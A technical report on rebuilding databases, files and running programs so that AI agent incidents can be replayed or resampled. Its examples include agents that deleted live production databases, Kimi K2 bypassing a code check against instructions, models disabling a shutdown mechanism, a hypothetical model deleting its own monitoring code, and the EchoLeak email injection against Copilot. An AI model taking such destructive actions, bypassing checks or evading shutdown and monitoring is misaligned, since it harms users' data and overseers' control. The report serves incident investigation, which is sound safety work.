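# Reconstructing the outside world to rerun AI agent incidents

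## What does it take to rerun an AI agent incident?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task by using tools. It can run commands, query databases, open web pages and send messages. It sometimes works for hours without human direction. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses "incident" to mean an event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. After an incident, investigators can run the agent again from a point before the harmful action, under the same conditions or with one condition changed, and compare the result with the original run.

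Rerunning an incident takes more than the model, because an agent's behaviour also depends on the files, databases, web pages, outside services and people it dealt with. Many of these will have changed by the time anyone investigates, some because of the agent. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database, containing real customers' data, of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. The same call to the cloud provider also deleted the backups, according to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that in July an agent emptied all 22 tables of another developer's live database. To repeat either run, an investigator would first have to restore the data.

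### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. Its world state, w, is everything outside the model that its actions can read or change. Its context, c, is the exact text and images that the model receives at one step. Each step t then goes as follows:

1. The model reads the context cₜ and produces an action aₜ, usually after some written reasoning.
2. A tool carries out the action, and the world state goes from wₜ to wₜ₊₁. Other people and programs may be changing it at the same time.
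3. The tool returns an observation oₜ, such as the text of a page or an error message.
4. The program around the model adds aₜ and oₜ to the context, which becomes cₜ₊₁. If the text has grown too long, the program shortens it.

The recorded sequence of inputs, reasoning, actions and observations is the transcript.

Language models choose their output partly at random, so the context determines only the probability of each action. In symbols, aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ), where π is the model with its settings. The world state does not appear in this expression because it affects the model only through observations, each of which covers a small part of it. If two different worlds would have returned identical observations up to step t, the model's next action has the same probabilities in both, even if the database is a scratch copy in one and holds every customer's records in the other.

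*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses s for the state from which the agent decides, meaning its standing instructions, tool descriptions and message history. This report calls that the context, not the state of the world. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) makes a further distinction between an execution and the record that a logger keeps of it, which can omit much of what happened. The logs behind that study preserved the names of the tools that each agent called, but did not consistently preserve the tools' inputs or outputs.

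### An invented incident: the deleted database

In an invented example, a software company keeps two databases with a cloud provider, db-east and db-west. One holds made-up customer records for testing and the other holds real ones. An engineer asks an agent to clean up the test database.

The agent searches the project's files and finds a configuration file with both names in it, but no note of which is which. It opens a page on the company's internal wiki that lists db-east as the test database. That was correct until the spring, when a team swapped the two and nobody edited the page. Next the agent calls the cloud provider's API (application programming interface, the commands programs use to operate a service) and requests the details of db-east. The response gives a size, a creation date and the number of open connections, which is 40, a lot for a test database. The agent then writes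 to a colleague of the engineer that it is ready to delete db-east as part of the test clean-up, and the colleague answers "go ahead". The agent calls the API again and deletes db-east, which holds the real customers' data.

The fact that mattered, which database was live, was part of the world state throughout, but no observation showed it directly. The 40 connections were indirect evidence of it, and the wiki page suggested the wrong database.

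### Ignorance and indifference

The agent may have deleted db-east out of ignorance, not recognising the harm because it relied on the wiki page and drew no conclusion from the connections. Or it may have been indifferent, recognising that db-east might be live but deleting it anyway because that finished the task. The deletion looks the same in the provider's logs in both cases.

Ignorance and indifference need different repairs, however. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on "model forensics", distinguishes mistakes, in which a system causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, in which the system knows that an action violates the user's intent and proceeds. The post considers a model that deletes the code meant to monitor it. If the model was merely confused, a simple filter that holds back destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model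 meant to escape monitoring, it will find a way round the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive measures. Indifference is less serious than deliberate subversion, but a similar argument applies to the deleted database. Correcting the wiki page would fix the problem if the agent acted out of ignorance, but would do little if it would have gone ahead even with the correct page in its context.

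Investigators cannot assume either explanation. The same post collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a benign explanation. In one, models solving mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, but stopped doing so once the researchers made clear that the instruction to allow shutdown took priority over the problems. Sometimes the public evidence cannot settle the question, as with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract private data. Ezell and colleagues conclude that Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from trusted requests, or may have recognised them and complied anyway.

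Ezell and colleagues sort an agent's errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. Ignorance can be a failure of observation (the agent overlooks the 40 connections) or of understanding (it registers the number but not what the number implies). Indifference is a failure of decision-making. Ezell and colleagues stress that these categories describe observable flaws in behaviour and do not assume a human-like mind. The same applies to "knew" and "recognised" here.

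The easiest way to choose between the explanations is to read the agent's written reasoning. *AM-Bench* (2026) asks three yes-or-no questions about it: whether the agent shows awareness of a threat, whether it shows awareness of an opportunity to misbehave, and whether it recognises that taking the opportunity would be inappropriate. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses the reasoning to separate harms that an agent planned from harms it caused by accident while pursuing a harmless goal. But written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, and explanations given after the event are even weaker evidence. Futurism noted that the PocketOS founder's account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis and is therefore not wholly reliable.

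The July case has the same difficulty. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure, which sounds harmless, but it had entered the live database in the setting for a "shadow" database. Prisma, which makes the tool, says the shadow database is wiped at the start of every run, without a confirmation prompt. The agent later stopped, reported the loss and took the blame. All of this is consistent with the agent not knowing that the command would wipe the live database, though a confession is poor evidence of what it had recognised ten minutes earlier.

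Rerunning an incident lets researchers test explanations for what the model did. *Model Incrimination* describes reading the model's reasoning to form hypotheses, then changing something in the environment to check them. In an example from the forensics post, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic code check to a project and commit a file, but errors already in the project blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors. If it was avoiding effort, it should have bypassed the check less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it mistakenly believed that the errors should stay, it should sometimes have recommended leaving them when the researchers described the situation in the third person. It never did, so the workaround was not an accident. It was harder to establish whether the model also understood that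 the user would disapprove. The researchers gave it chances to hide what it had done, and it took none of them, but they regard this as weak evidence because the test may have confused the model.

Reruns can also overturn a published explanation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first attributed several 2026 incidents to a false belief that real systems were simulated. After resampling experiments and other analyses, it withdrew that explanation and attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness instead.

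### Three kinds of rerun

**Replay** returns recorded responses instead of making live calls. For the deleted database, a replay program would intercept the request for the wiki page and return the stored text. It would also supply the recorded API responses and the "go ahead". Nothing outside the program needs to exist, but the record must be complete.

If the model's outputs also come from the record, the run repeats exactly. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) tested this on six recorded failures with simulated model calls, and 20 repetitions gave identical results. This kind of replay is useful for testing the code around the model. Their system can serve part of a run from the record and execute the rest with new code. The replay gives no information about why the model acted as it did, because the model never runs.

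If the model does run, it may diverge from the original run, for example by requesting the details of db-west, which the original agent never requested. The recording contains no response for such a divergence. Khatchadourian therefore holds that a list of stored responses is insufficient without a rule for unmatched calls.

**Resampling** starts from a prefix, the part of the transcript up to a chosen point, and draws new continuations from the model, usually many times. To draw a single next action, investigators need only the model and its exact context at that point. They do not need a database, because a deletion the model proposes is not carried out. They could give the model the context that ended with "go ahead" a hundred times and count how often it proposes the deletion, then correct the wiki text in the context and count again. If the count fell sharply, that would favour ignorance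 as the explanation for the deletion.

A single rerun with newly sampled outputs provides very little evidence of how an agent behaves. Khatchadourian considers an agent that gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Three runs will all agree 73% of the time, and eight runs about 43% of the time, so a few matching reruns can easily miss the rarer behaviour.

Resampling at several points can also show where an agent became committed to the harm. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent reads a message with a planted instruction, decides to give a refund and then issues it. The call that issues the refund only carries out the decision made in the step before. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which resampling the agent's choice still changes the outcome. In the database case, that step might be the reading of the wiki page, long before the deletion.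 But Shah validated the method on artificial models with a known cause planted in them, and excludes real tools with side effects. Once a continuation runs past its first new action, something has to supply results for the model's tool calls. Anthropic used another Claude model for this, and acknowledges that simulated responses cannot perfectly reproduce the original environment.

Replay and resampling combine well. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restarts a group of cooperating agents, feeds them recorded results up to a chosen step, and then runs everything live. It stops if any request during the replay fails to match the record. Across 536 failed runs of web tasks, starting from scratch reproduced the same failure 67.97% of the time. Replaying the recorded steps first raised this to 80.78%, so nearly a fifth of the attempts still came out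 differently. The guarantee for the replayed steps holds only if investigators have reset, isolated or restored any relevant outside state, a condition that matters a good deal outside the laboratory.

In **a full rerun**, investigators rebuild the environment and let the agent act in it with live tools that operate on the copy. If the agent queries db-west this time, the copy can return a result, and if it deletes db-east, investigators can see what else breaks. But they have to restore or imitate every part of the world state that the agent can reach.

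*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reruns agent failures under ideal conditions, in the simulated back office of an online shop where the same action in the same state always has the same effect. To restore the world before a given step, the program repeats every earlier action and checks that each observation matches the original byte for byte. A second model then proposes one replacement action, and the original agent continues from there five times. Canale and Soulis compare the success rate of these runs with that of five more runs that continue from the agent's original action, so that lucky recoveries do not count as evidence about the cause. This comparison was necessary because, even with a perfectly restored world, 40 of 143 candidate runs did not keep their original outcome reliably enough for the benchmark. On the remaining failures, replacements from the best-scoring model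 raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the comparison runs.

No company's real systems behave so predictably. A rerun of the database incident would start from whatever copies people happened to keep.

### What needs restoring, and who holds it

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) argues that an effect is always a contrast with something that happened, so the record a provider keeps limits what anyone can estimate afterwards. Rerunning the invented incident requires restoring five things, and no single party has them all.

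| To restore | In the invented incident | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Database | The contents of db-east before the deletion, and the programs connected to it | The company, if it made backups; the cloud provider, if it keeps its own |
| Files | The configuration file and the rest of the project as they stood that day | The company, if the agent ran on its machines; the agent platform, if it ran in a temporary environment there |
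| Web page | The wiki page with the outdated entry | The company or the wiki's host, in the page's revision history |
| API responses | The details of db-east and the reply to the deletion call | The agent platform, in the transcript; the cloud provider, in its logs |
| Human reply | "Go ahead" | The chat service, for the words; the colleague, for what they meant and what a clearer question would have drawn |

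After the PocketOS deletion, the backups appeared to be lost. Railway, the cloud provider, explained that the call had only made them look unavailable, and that it keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite even for customers who haven't set up any. Within days Railway also changed the API. The deletion call had taken effect immediately and couldn't be undone, but Tom's Hardware reported that the same call now leaves a 48-hour window for recovery. An investigator who sent the original command to the live service after that change would have seen a milder result than the agent caused. Reproducing the July case would take a copy of the files as well as the database, because the tool rebuilt the database from an outdated folder on disk. Two tables disappeared entirely because the folder had no description of them.

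Investigators also need the same model. Ezell and colleagues list its exact version among the requirements for reconstruction, along with settings such as the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Providers update and withdraw hosted models, and *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, treats the same prompt a month later as a new experiment. Even with the same settings, the output may differ. Shah points out that hosted models vary even at temperature zero and that some current ones may not accept a temperature setting, but a model on a local machine did repeat exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. The recorded settings may also be wrong. In Khatchadourian's study, the logs for Anthropic's models showed a temperature of zero, although the requests had not set one.

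## When is the recorded transcript enough?

The transcript is usually the easiest part of an incident to preserve. If it is complete, investigators can replay what the agent saw and did without restoring the outside world. The transcript is not enough when they also need to know what the agent would have seen if it had done something else.

### Record and replay before agents

Programmers have long used record and replay to catch bugs that appear only occasionally. *Get Experience from Practice* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains that most of a program's execution is deterministic, so a recorder needs to log only the nondeterministic parts, such as user input, results from the operating system and the order in which parallel threads ran. To replay the run, the debugger executes the program again and injects each logged value at the point where it originally arrived.

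In an ordinary program, the faulty code is usually deterministic, so it runs afresh in every replay and the programmer can watch it fail. Agents don't fit this scheme, because the part that investigators most want to examine, the model's choice of action, is partly random. Replaying a logged choice only repeats it, without running the model again.

Feng and colleagues' system, AgentRR, summarises successful runs into "experiences", which range from precise clicks to general plans, and uses them to guide an agent through similar tasks later. Check functions block steps that fall outside safe limits. This approach suits tasks and environments that change between runs, but it gives up exact repetition, and an investigator needs to reproduce the particular run that went wrong.

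### Intercepting, storing and matching calls

Replay tools for agents differ in their details but follow the same steps:

1. During the original run, a recorder intercepts each call to the model or to a tool.
2. It passes the call on, then stores the request and the response, usually with their place in the sequence.
3. During the replay, the program intercepts each call again, looks for a stored request that matches, and returns the stored response without contacting the real service.
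4. If nothing matches, the run has diverged. The program must stop or get a response from somewhere else.

The recorder can intercept network calls without changes to the agent's code. In their conference talk *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It*, Chawla and Koul (2026) advise against this because much of an agent's work, such as searching local documents or running tools inside the same program, never uses the network. In Chronicle, their replay system, developers instead mark each function to record. But if they forget to mark one whose result can vary, it runs live during the replay and no check catches the mistake. Even a marked function causes trouble if it reads a clock or a database, because its output then depends on more than the recorded input.

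A program that returns recorded responses in their original order can give the agent the wrong one. If the agent in a rerun of the database incident asks for the details of db-east before it opens the wiki page, the program would answer the API request with the text of the wiki page. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent reads two business records in the opposite order and the test fails for a reason unrelated to the agent's behaviour. The paper's method therefore matches each call by its standardised arguments and by the state of the simulated session. The state matters because the same request can require different responses. A request for the details of db-east should return a size and a creation date before the deletion, and an error after it.

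Chawla and Koul's program answers the kth call to a function with that function's kth recorded response. It raises an error if the agent calls a function more or fewer times than in the original run, but it doesn't detect a change in the order of calls if each function is called the same number of times. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a stricter rule for model calls, which computes a fingerprint of the entire request, including the instructions, tool definitions and model name, so changing one word produces a different fingerprint. Luan and colleagues check a request's content and its position in the sequence, and don't search later in the record for another match.

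A strict matching rule rejects requests that differ from the recording in harmless ways, such as a new timestamp, while a loose one may return the recorded response to a different request. The loose rule is more dangerous for investigators because the replay continues with the wrong response in the agent's context, whereas a rejection under the strict rule visibly stops the replay.

### What a perfect replay measures

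*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a tool that records an agent's traffic through a proxy program between the agent and the network. A matching function, K(s), supplies the key for finding the recorded response to each request. Mudasiru ran 250 replays across five workloads with all outside network access blocked and reports a fidelity of 1.0, the maximum.

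In *agrepl*, the tool's documentation, Taiwrash describes replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution". The agent's own code runs again, but the model's outputs come from the record like everything else, which also explains why the median step took 98.3% less time. The perfect score therefore means that, on those workloads, the proxy captured what the agent's code needed and the matching function found it again. An incident could score 1.0 whether the model would repeat it in every run or in one run in a thousand.

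The score also doesn't measure whether the outside world has stayed the same. *Proof of Execution* (2026) states explicitly that replay fidelity is consistency with the recorded context, and that the world may be quite different at the time of the replay.

Full replay can't show whether a new safeguard would have prevented the harm. Chawla and Koul tested this on their six recorded failures. In one, an order to sell $1,000 of stock became a sale of 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. When they replayed every response from the record, the original code, the repaired code and a harmless edit all failed the test, because the replay returned the recorded sale regardless of changes to the tool's code. When they replayed only the model's first decision and ran the tool live, the test gave the correct result for all six failures.

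### When does a transcript count as reproducible?

A more demanding test is to repeat the recorded actions. For a coding agent, this means starting from the same version of the project and redoing every file edit and command. The edits should produce the same files, and the commands should print exactly the same output. If they don't, the original run depended on something missing from the transcript, such as an installed package or a random seed.

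Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, applied a test of this kind to 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. They reran the recorded code without a model. A run counted as reproduced only if the rerun matched the original's printed output, database changes and test results. With the original settings, as far as they could reconstruct them, 42 runs matched. When they also reset the random number generator before each recorded step, 68 matched.

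Most of the difference was superficial. In 25 runs, the output first differed from the original in text about login token expiry. Liu and Lu let these runs continue, and 24 ended with the same database changes and test results as the original; the other's end state is unknown. But in four runs, the printed output and test results matched while the database contents differed. Identical text is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an identical world. Ignoring login token differences is safer when the actions are fixed, because a live model might react to the changed text.

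*Repair or Resample?* sets out four conditions under which replaying the start of a run reconstructs it faithfully:

1. The task, starting state, code and configuration stay fixed.
2. The software around the model always does the same thing when it has the same state, input and recorded result.
3. The record includes every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the state.
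4. The replay program returns a recorded result only after checking the position and content of the request, and it also checks each reconstructed step against the original.

These conditions don't require the model or any outside service to be deterministic, since neither runs during the replayed part. But they cover only what the agents could observe. If an agent created a file on a remote service, replaying the stored message "success" doesn't create the file again. Once the run goes live, the agent may look for the file and not find it.

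Luan and colleagues reran 536 failures from 200 web tasks, each attempted by three multi-agent frameworks using the same DeepSeek model at temperature zero. Replaying the steps before a failure made a single rerun more likely to reproduce it. It also raised the share of failures reproduced in all three reruns from 41.42% to 52.43%.

Every replayed step passed its check, so the remaining mismatches arose mostly after the replay had ended. The replay covered only two or three steps in 71% of the cases. For single attempts, the improvement over a complete rerun was 9.8 percentage points in those cases and 25.7 points where the replay covered nine steps or more. Some of the later variation came from the outside world, such as when Wikipedia's API responded normally to one task's original run but rejected the rerun for sending too many requests. Some also came from the language model that judged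 whether two failures were the same, because it missed some real matches.

The same experiment shows how little a changed outcome reveals about a cause. Complete reruns without guidance turned 6.90% of the failures into successes within three attempts. But when Luan and colleagues reran 54 runs that had originally succeeded, 85 of the 162 attempts failed. In one "repaired" run, the agents had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. They never obtained the weather records, and reached the accepted answer of 30% from general historical patterns. Replaying the start of a run and then giving the agents specific guidance at a suspicious step succeeded in 20.15% of cases with a single attempt. However, the experiment didn't separate the effect of the guidance from the effect of choosing the right step.

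### Where the recording runs out

The transcript is enough for resampling a single next action if it preserves the exact context, including the tool definitions and any summary that replaced older text. It is much less likely to be enough for longer reruns, because each further step may produce a call that the recording doesn't contain. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of producing such a call, regardless of what came before. The chance that a rerun stays inside the recording for n steps is then 0.9ⁿ, which is about 12% for 20 steps. By the seventh step, the rerun is more likely than not to have left the recording. For an even chance of lasting 20 steps, the risk per step would have to be about 3.4%.

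The 10% is an assumption, and real agents don't diverge at a steady rate. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models, including the now-old GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, ten times on each of 19 tasks, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. The models, all now old, chose similar sequences of tools, averaging 0.87 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, but the arguments they supplied overlapped by only 0.69. Sixty percent of first divergences came in the first two steps, though even the hard tasks needed only about three calls on average, which left little room for later ones. Many of the differences were trivial, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. A matching rule that ignores capitalization would handle that example, but not a differently worded search.

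In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) restarted runs of longer coding tasks at 30% and 70% of their length, in rebuilt environments, and let the same model continue at temperature zero. A 4-billion-parameter model departed from its original commands in 90–96% of these continuations, and a 14-billion-parameter model did so in 50–53%. After the restart at 30%, the smaller model repeated an average of 27% of its remaining original actions before the first difference, and the larger model repeated 74%. Faults in the rebuilt environments are unlikely to explain the differences, because 99.99% of the commands that were repeated to rebuild them returned the same success or error code as before. The two models used different compressed number formats, which probably accounts for some of the gap between them. Any change in a command's wording counted as a difference, so these figures overstate how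 often the agent sought new information, but they are a fair guide to how soon a strict replay program would have to stop.

Discarding reruns in which the agent requests something the recording lacks biases the results. Suppose an investigator reruns the database incident a hundred times. In 40 runs the agent asks for the details of db-west, which weren't recorded, and in 54 of the other 60 it deletes db-east. If the investigator drops the 40, the reported deletion rate will be 90%. The true rate could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, depending on what the agent would have done after seeing the details. The agent took an extra precaution only in the discarded runs, so the reported rate probably makes it look more reckless than it is.

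Editing the context can also create contradictions. If investigators correct the wiki text in the context and the agent reopens the page two steps later, the replay program will return the old text and the agent will see both versions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) describe a related problem in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. If an error has already changed the world, repairing only the agent's history creates a combination of history and world that would not have occurred. They recommend restarting from before the error, or changing the history and the world together.

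When a call has no match in the transcript, investigators can stop the run, as Luan and colleagues do, or have a language model invent a response. They can also send the call to the current service, but the service may have changed, and the agent could harm it again. To get the response the original agent would have received, they need a copy of the system it was calling.

### Variation in the model and in the world

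Two reruns can differ because the model chose differently or the world responded differently. Khatchadourian points out that if the agent calls live services again, the results mix the two causes. As long as the recording applies, replay holds the world's responses fixed, so any differences come from the model.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always choose the highest-scoring next piece of text, but a hosted model's output still varies because the scores can shift for reasons that a transcript doesn't record. Chawla and Koul explain that a provider processes many customers' requests in one batch, and that the batch's composition affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computers round at each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which is occasionally enough to change which piece of text scores highest. Many models also send each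 piece of text through a few specialised sub-networks, or "experts", with limited capacity. If other customers' requests fill an expert, the text takes a different route.

Investigators can measure this variation by sampling repeatedly. If the model proposes the deletion in 30 of 100 samples, the true rate is probably between about 21% and 40%, and 10,000 samples would narrow the range to about one percentage point on either side. More samples don't correct an error in the reconstructed world. If the rebuilt wiki shows today's corrected page, the agent might delete db-east in 2% of reruns, and 10,000 reruns would only estimate that wrong rate more precisely.

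An experiment by Pakhomov and Nijkamp shows that restored copies of a run can agree with one another and still differ from the original. They used a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, with a fixed program in place of the model, and saved its state at 24 points. They then restored each state five times with the same random seed. The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state omitted the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference. The final result was the same throughout, so comparing outcomes would have missed the error.

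Replacing a retired model version is more like introducing an error in the reconstructed world than like sampling variation, because the replacement has different output probabilities and no number of samples from it will recover the original's. Investigators may not know that the model was replaced. Luan and colleagues recorded the model name they requested from a hosted service, but couldn't confirm which revision produced the responses. The "exact" mode in *NovaFabric* therefore only reports whether a run has the fixed settings that exact repetition would need, without rerunning anything. For hosted models, Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest comparing the distribution of results over many continuations.

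### Checks the agent never made

Even if the model repeated itself perfectly, investigators would sometimes need more than the transcript. An agent that didn't recognise a harm may still have been careless if a simple check would have revealed it. In the invented incident, the agent never looked at the records inside db-east. If it had asked for ten rows, it might have seen payments from that morning, which would have shown that the database was live. Or the rows might have looked like test data, and the check wouldn't have helped. Whether the agent was careless depends partly on which of these it would have found. Investigators can't learn that from the transcript, because it contains results only for the calls the agent made.

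Investigators can write an invented result into the context, one of the interventions in Shah's method, and resample to see whether the agent still proposes the deletion. If it does so even after seeing that morning's payments, not knowing about them is a poor explanation for the deletion. But resampling shows only how the agent responds to each possible result. To determine which result it would have received, investigators need to know the state of db-east that day.

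Even an engineer who knows that db-east was live can't say exactly what the check would have returned. It might have returned an error because the agent's account lacked permission to read the records, or it might have returned ten rows from a table of country names. To find out, someone has to run the check, with the agent's permissions, on a copy of the database as it stood before the deletion.

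Canale and Soulis do the equivalent in their simulated online shop, where a second model chooses an action that the agent never took and the restored world returns its real result. Some tasks depend on an internal memo with an innocuous title that changes the promised delivery dates. If the agent never opened the memo, the second model can choose to open it, and the agent then continues with the memo's text in its context. The program strips free text from the replacement action so that the second model can't give the agent a hint, and any improvement has to come from what the restored world returns.

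What a skipped check would have shown doesn't settle what the agent recognised. If it wrote that db-east might be live and then skipped the check, that is evidence of indifference even if the rows would have looked like test data. Hindsight can also mislead investigators. An agent could make countless checks, and the one investigators now know mattered may have been much harder to pick out before the deletion. Canale and Soulis had models diagnose failed runs afterwards, and had some of them also supervise runs as they unfolded, without knowing how each would end. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosis but the weakest of the five supervisors, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs when it had to step in live.

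## How are databases, files and running programs restored?

Even if nobody copied db-east just before the deletion, investigators may be able to restore it to that point. Many databases keep a log of changes, which investigators can apply to an older copy.

### An old copy and a log of changes

PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, writes every change to its data files into a write-ahead log. The log exists mainly for recovery after a crash, but administrators can also use it to return to a moment of their choice. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* sets out the procedure:

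1. An administrator makes a base backup, a copy of all the database's files. Normal use can continue during the copying.
2. From then on, the server copies each completed segment of the log to an archive, which can be on another machine.
3. After an incident, the administrator restores the base backup and sets a stopping point, such as 10:05.
4. The server applies the logged changes in order and stops at that point.

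Files may change while the administrator copies them, so the base backup is often inconsistent until the server has replayed the log. The stopping point therefore has to be later than the end of the base backup.

The recovered copy includes every database on the server, since PostgreSQL can't recover just one of them this way. It lacks later edits to the configuration files, which contain the rules on who may connect. It also lacks the programs that were connected at the time. If investigators recovered db-east and let a rerun agent request its details, the response might show no open connections instead of 40. The rerun agent would then lack the best available hint that the database was live, so deleting it would be more excusable than it was for the original agent.

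A busy server produces a lot of log data, so replay takes longer the older the base backup is. The archive may also lack the last few minutes of changes. PostgreSQL archives a log segment, normally 16 MB, only once it is full, so on a quiet database the changes just before an incident may exist only on the server's own disk. Administrators can limit this gap by making the server close a segment every minute or so.

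### Branches for many reruns

Each rerun needs its own database because the agent may change the data. Making a full copy of a large database for each of a hundred reruns would take too much time and storage. A branching database avoids this by using copy-on-write. A new branch shares all its data with the original, and the system stores separate versions only of the parts that change afterwards.

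*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of branching a database. Neon, a cloud service based on PostgreSQL, creates a branch by marking a position in the log, and rebuilds the data from the log when a program reads it. Dolt arranges its data in a tree, much as the version control program Git does, so a new branch is only a new pointer to the tree's root. Neon took about 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch, mostly because it starts a separate server for each one. But Dolt's reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. No system finished all five of the benchmark's workloads within two hours.

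In one workload that resembles an investigation, a database fails a consistency check and an agent has to find which of 1,000 logged transactions caused the fault. It branches from an earlier state known to be good, replays the first 500 transactions and repeats the check. It halves the range each time, so it needs about ten branches. Neon and Dolt both completed this workload. Dolt used an extra 63.6 MB because it keeps the history of deleted branches. Neon's hourly figures showed no extra storage, though they can miss short-lived branches. Neon also allowed only 20 live branches at once, so investigators would have to run a hundred reruns in batches.

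Branching itself doesn't impose this limit. *Git4Data* (2026) describes a test in which 1,000 agents branched a database at the same time. Creating the branches added very little overhead, and the main bottleneck was agents competing for processors and disks.

Neon's guide to replayable agents, updated in November 2026, describes saving a database snapshot together with the agent's conversation when the agent pauses for approval of a risky action. To examine a run ten days later, a developer restores the snapshot to a new branch, which leaves the live database and users' work since then untouched. In the guide's example, the program saves the state after the model has proposed deleting a table. Investigators who resume from there can see what the agent does once somebody approves or rejects the proposal. To measure how often the model would make the proposal, they would have to remove it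 from the saved context and sample again. They could use the same snapshot, because the table still exists at that point.

### Files

Coding agents often work in a container, an isolated environment that has its own files and programs but shares the host computer's operating system kernel. Docker, a common container program, leaves the container's original files unchanged and writes every new or altered file to a separate layer on top. Saving this layer captures all the agent's changes to the container's own files, including any packages it installed. Git saves much less because it covers only committed files.

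*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores only the agent's workspace directory. Before each decision the model makes, the system saves a checkpoint of the file changes there and the matching context. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint to return to. On 82 engineering tasks, with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, agents using this system succeeded more often than agents that simply continued, restarted with notes or had a second model review each action. The system can't undo network requests or remove packages that the agent installed outside the workspace.

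AgentRewind also adds a note to the restored context about what the agent learned in its earlier attempts. The note helps the agent avoid repeating a mistake, but investigators would have to leave it out. An agent that has read that deleting db-east destroyed live data knows about a danger it didn't know about the first time.

### Running programs

A file snapshot leaves out anything that exists only in memory. Restoring the files would not bring back a web server the agent had started or an online form it had half filled in. The Linux tool CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace) saves the memory and other state of a group of running programs and later recreates the programs from the saved copy.

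*Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (Chai, Kong and colleagues, 2026) used CRIU with Podman, another container program, to train agents that operate graphical interfaces. The checkpoints include the browser's memory, which preserves details that don't appear in a screenshot or in the browser's stored data. Restoring a checkpoint took about 3 seconds in both test environments, while reaching the same point by repeating ten recorded actions took 15.7 seconds in one and 11.3 in the other. Repeating actions is also less reliable because page loading times vary.

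A network connection has two ends, and a checkpoint often contains only one of them. Chai and colleagues close the browser's connections when restoring it so that each copy can open new ones. A page that relied on a live connection may then reload or require the agent to log in again. Clocks cause a similar problem because a restored program continues from its old memory while the computer's clock shows today's date. Logins may have expired, and overdue jobs may start at once. Chai and colleagues compare what the agent would see before and after restoration, but acknowledge that this doesn't prove the two states are equivalent.

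The terminal session in which an agent enters its commands is also part of the state. It includes the current directory, background jobs and any variables the agent has set. If one of those variables directs commands to a test database and the restored session lacks it, the same command might go to the live database instead. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built Waypoint to save the session together with the files and running programs. Saving only the shell, the program that interprets the commands, isn't enough because the shell depends on the terminal device attached to it.

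DAPLab compared several ways of saving state on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, by letting an agent return to saved states and try alternatives:

- **Fresh starts:** The best of 20 separate attempts solved fewer than 30% of the tasks, after more than two hours.
- **Files only:** The agent did about as well as with fresh starts.
- **Files and program memory, without the full terminal session:** The agent did worse. The checkpoints took longer, and the missing session state confused it.
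- **Waypoint:** The agent matched the fresh starts in under ten minutes and eventually overtook them.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the third case's poor result came from confusion and how much from slow checkpoints. Still, a mostly restored environment can mislead an agent more than one that clearly starts from scratch.

### Whole machines

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A full snapshot contains its disk, memory and the state of its simulated hardware, so background jobs and terminal sessions survive. Connections to other machines still break, and the clock is wrong unless investigators reset it.

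The main drawback is the space needed to store the memory. Saving 4 GB of memory after each of 100 steps would take 400 GB before compression, even if the agent had changed only a few small files. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as unacceptable for long tasks and avoids it by restricting the agent. Its agents work in microVMs, which are lightweight virtual machines, and are not allowed to leave programs running in the background, so everything that must last from one turn to the next is on the disk. After each turn, the system saves only the parts of the disk that changed. To restore a state, it starts a new machine from the saved disk and gives the agent the matching context.

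One turn may contain several tool calls. SPROUT has no restore point between them, because the model chose them all at once and no context matches a half-finished turn. If the agent had requested the details of db-east and its deletion in the same turn, it would have chosen the deletion before seeing the 40 connections. Investigators would then have to restart before both calls.

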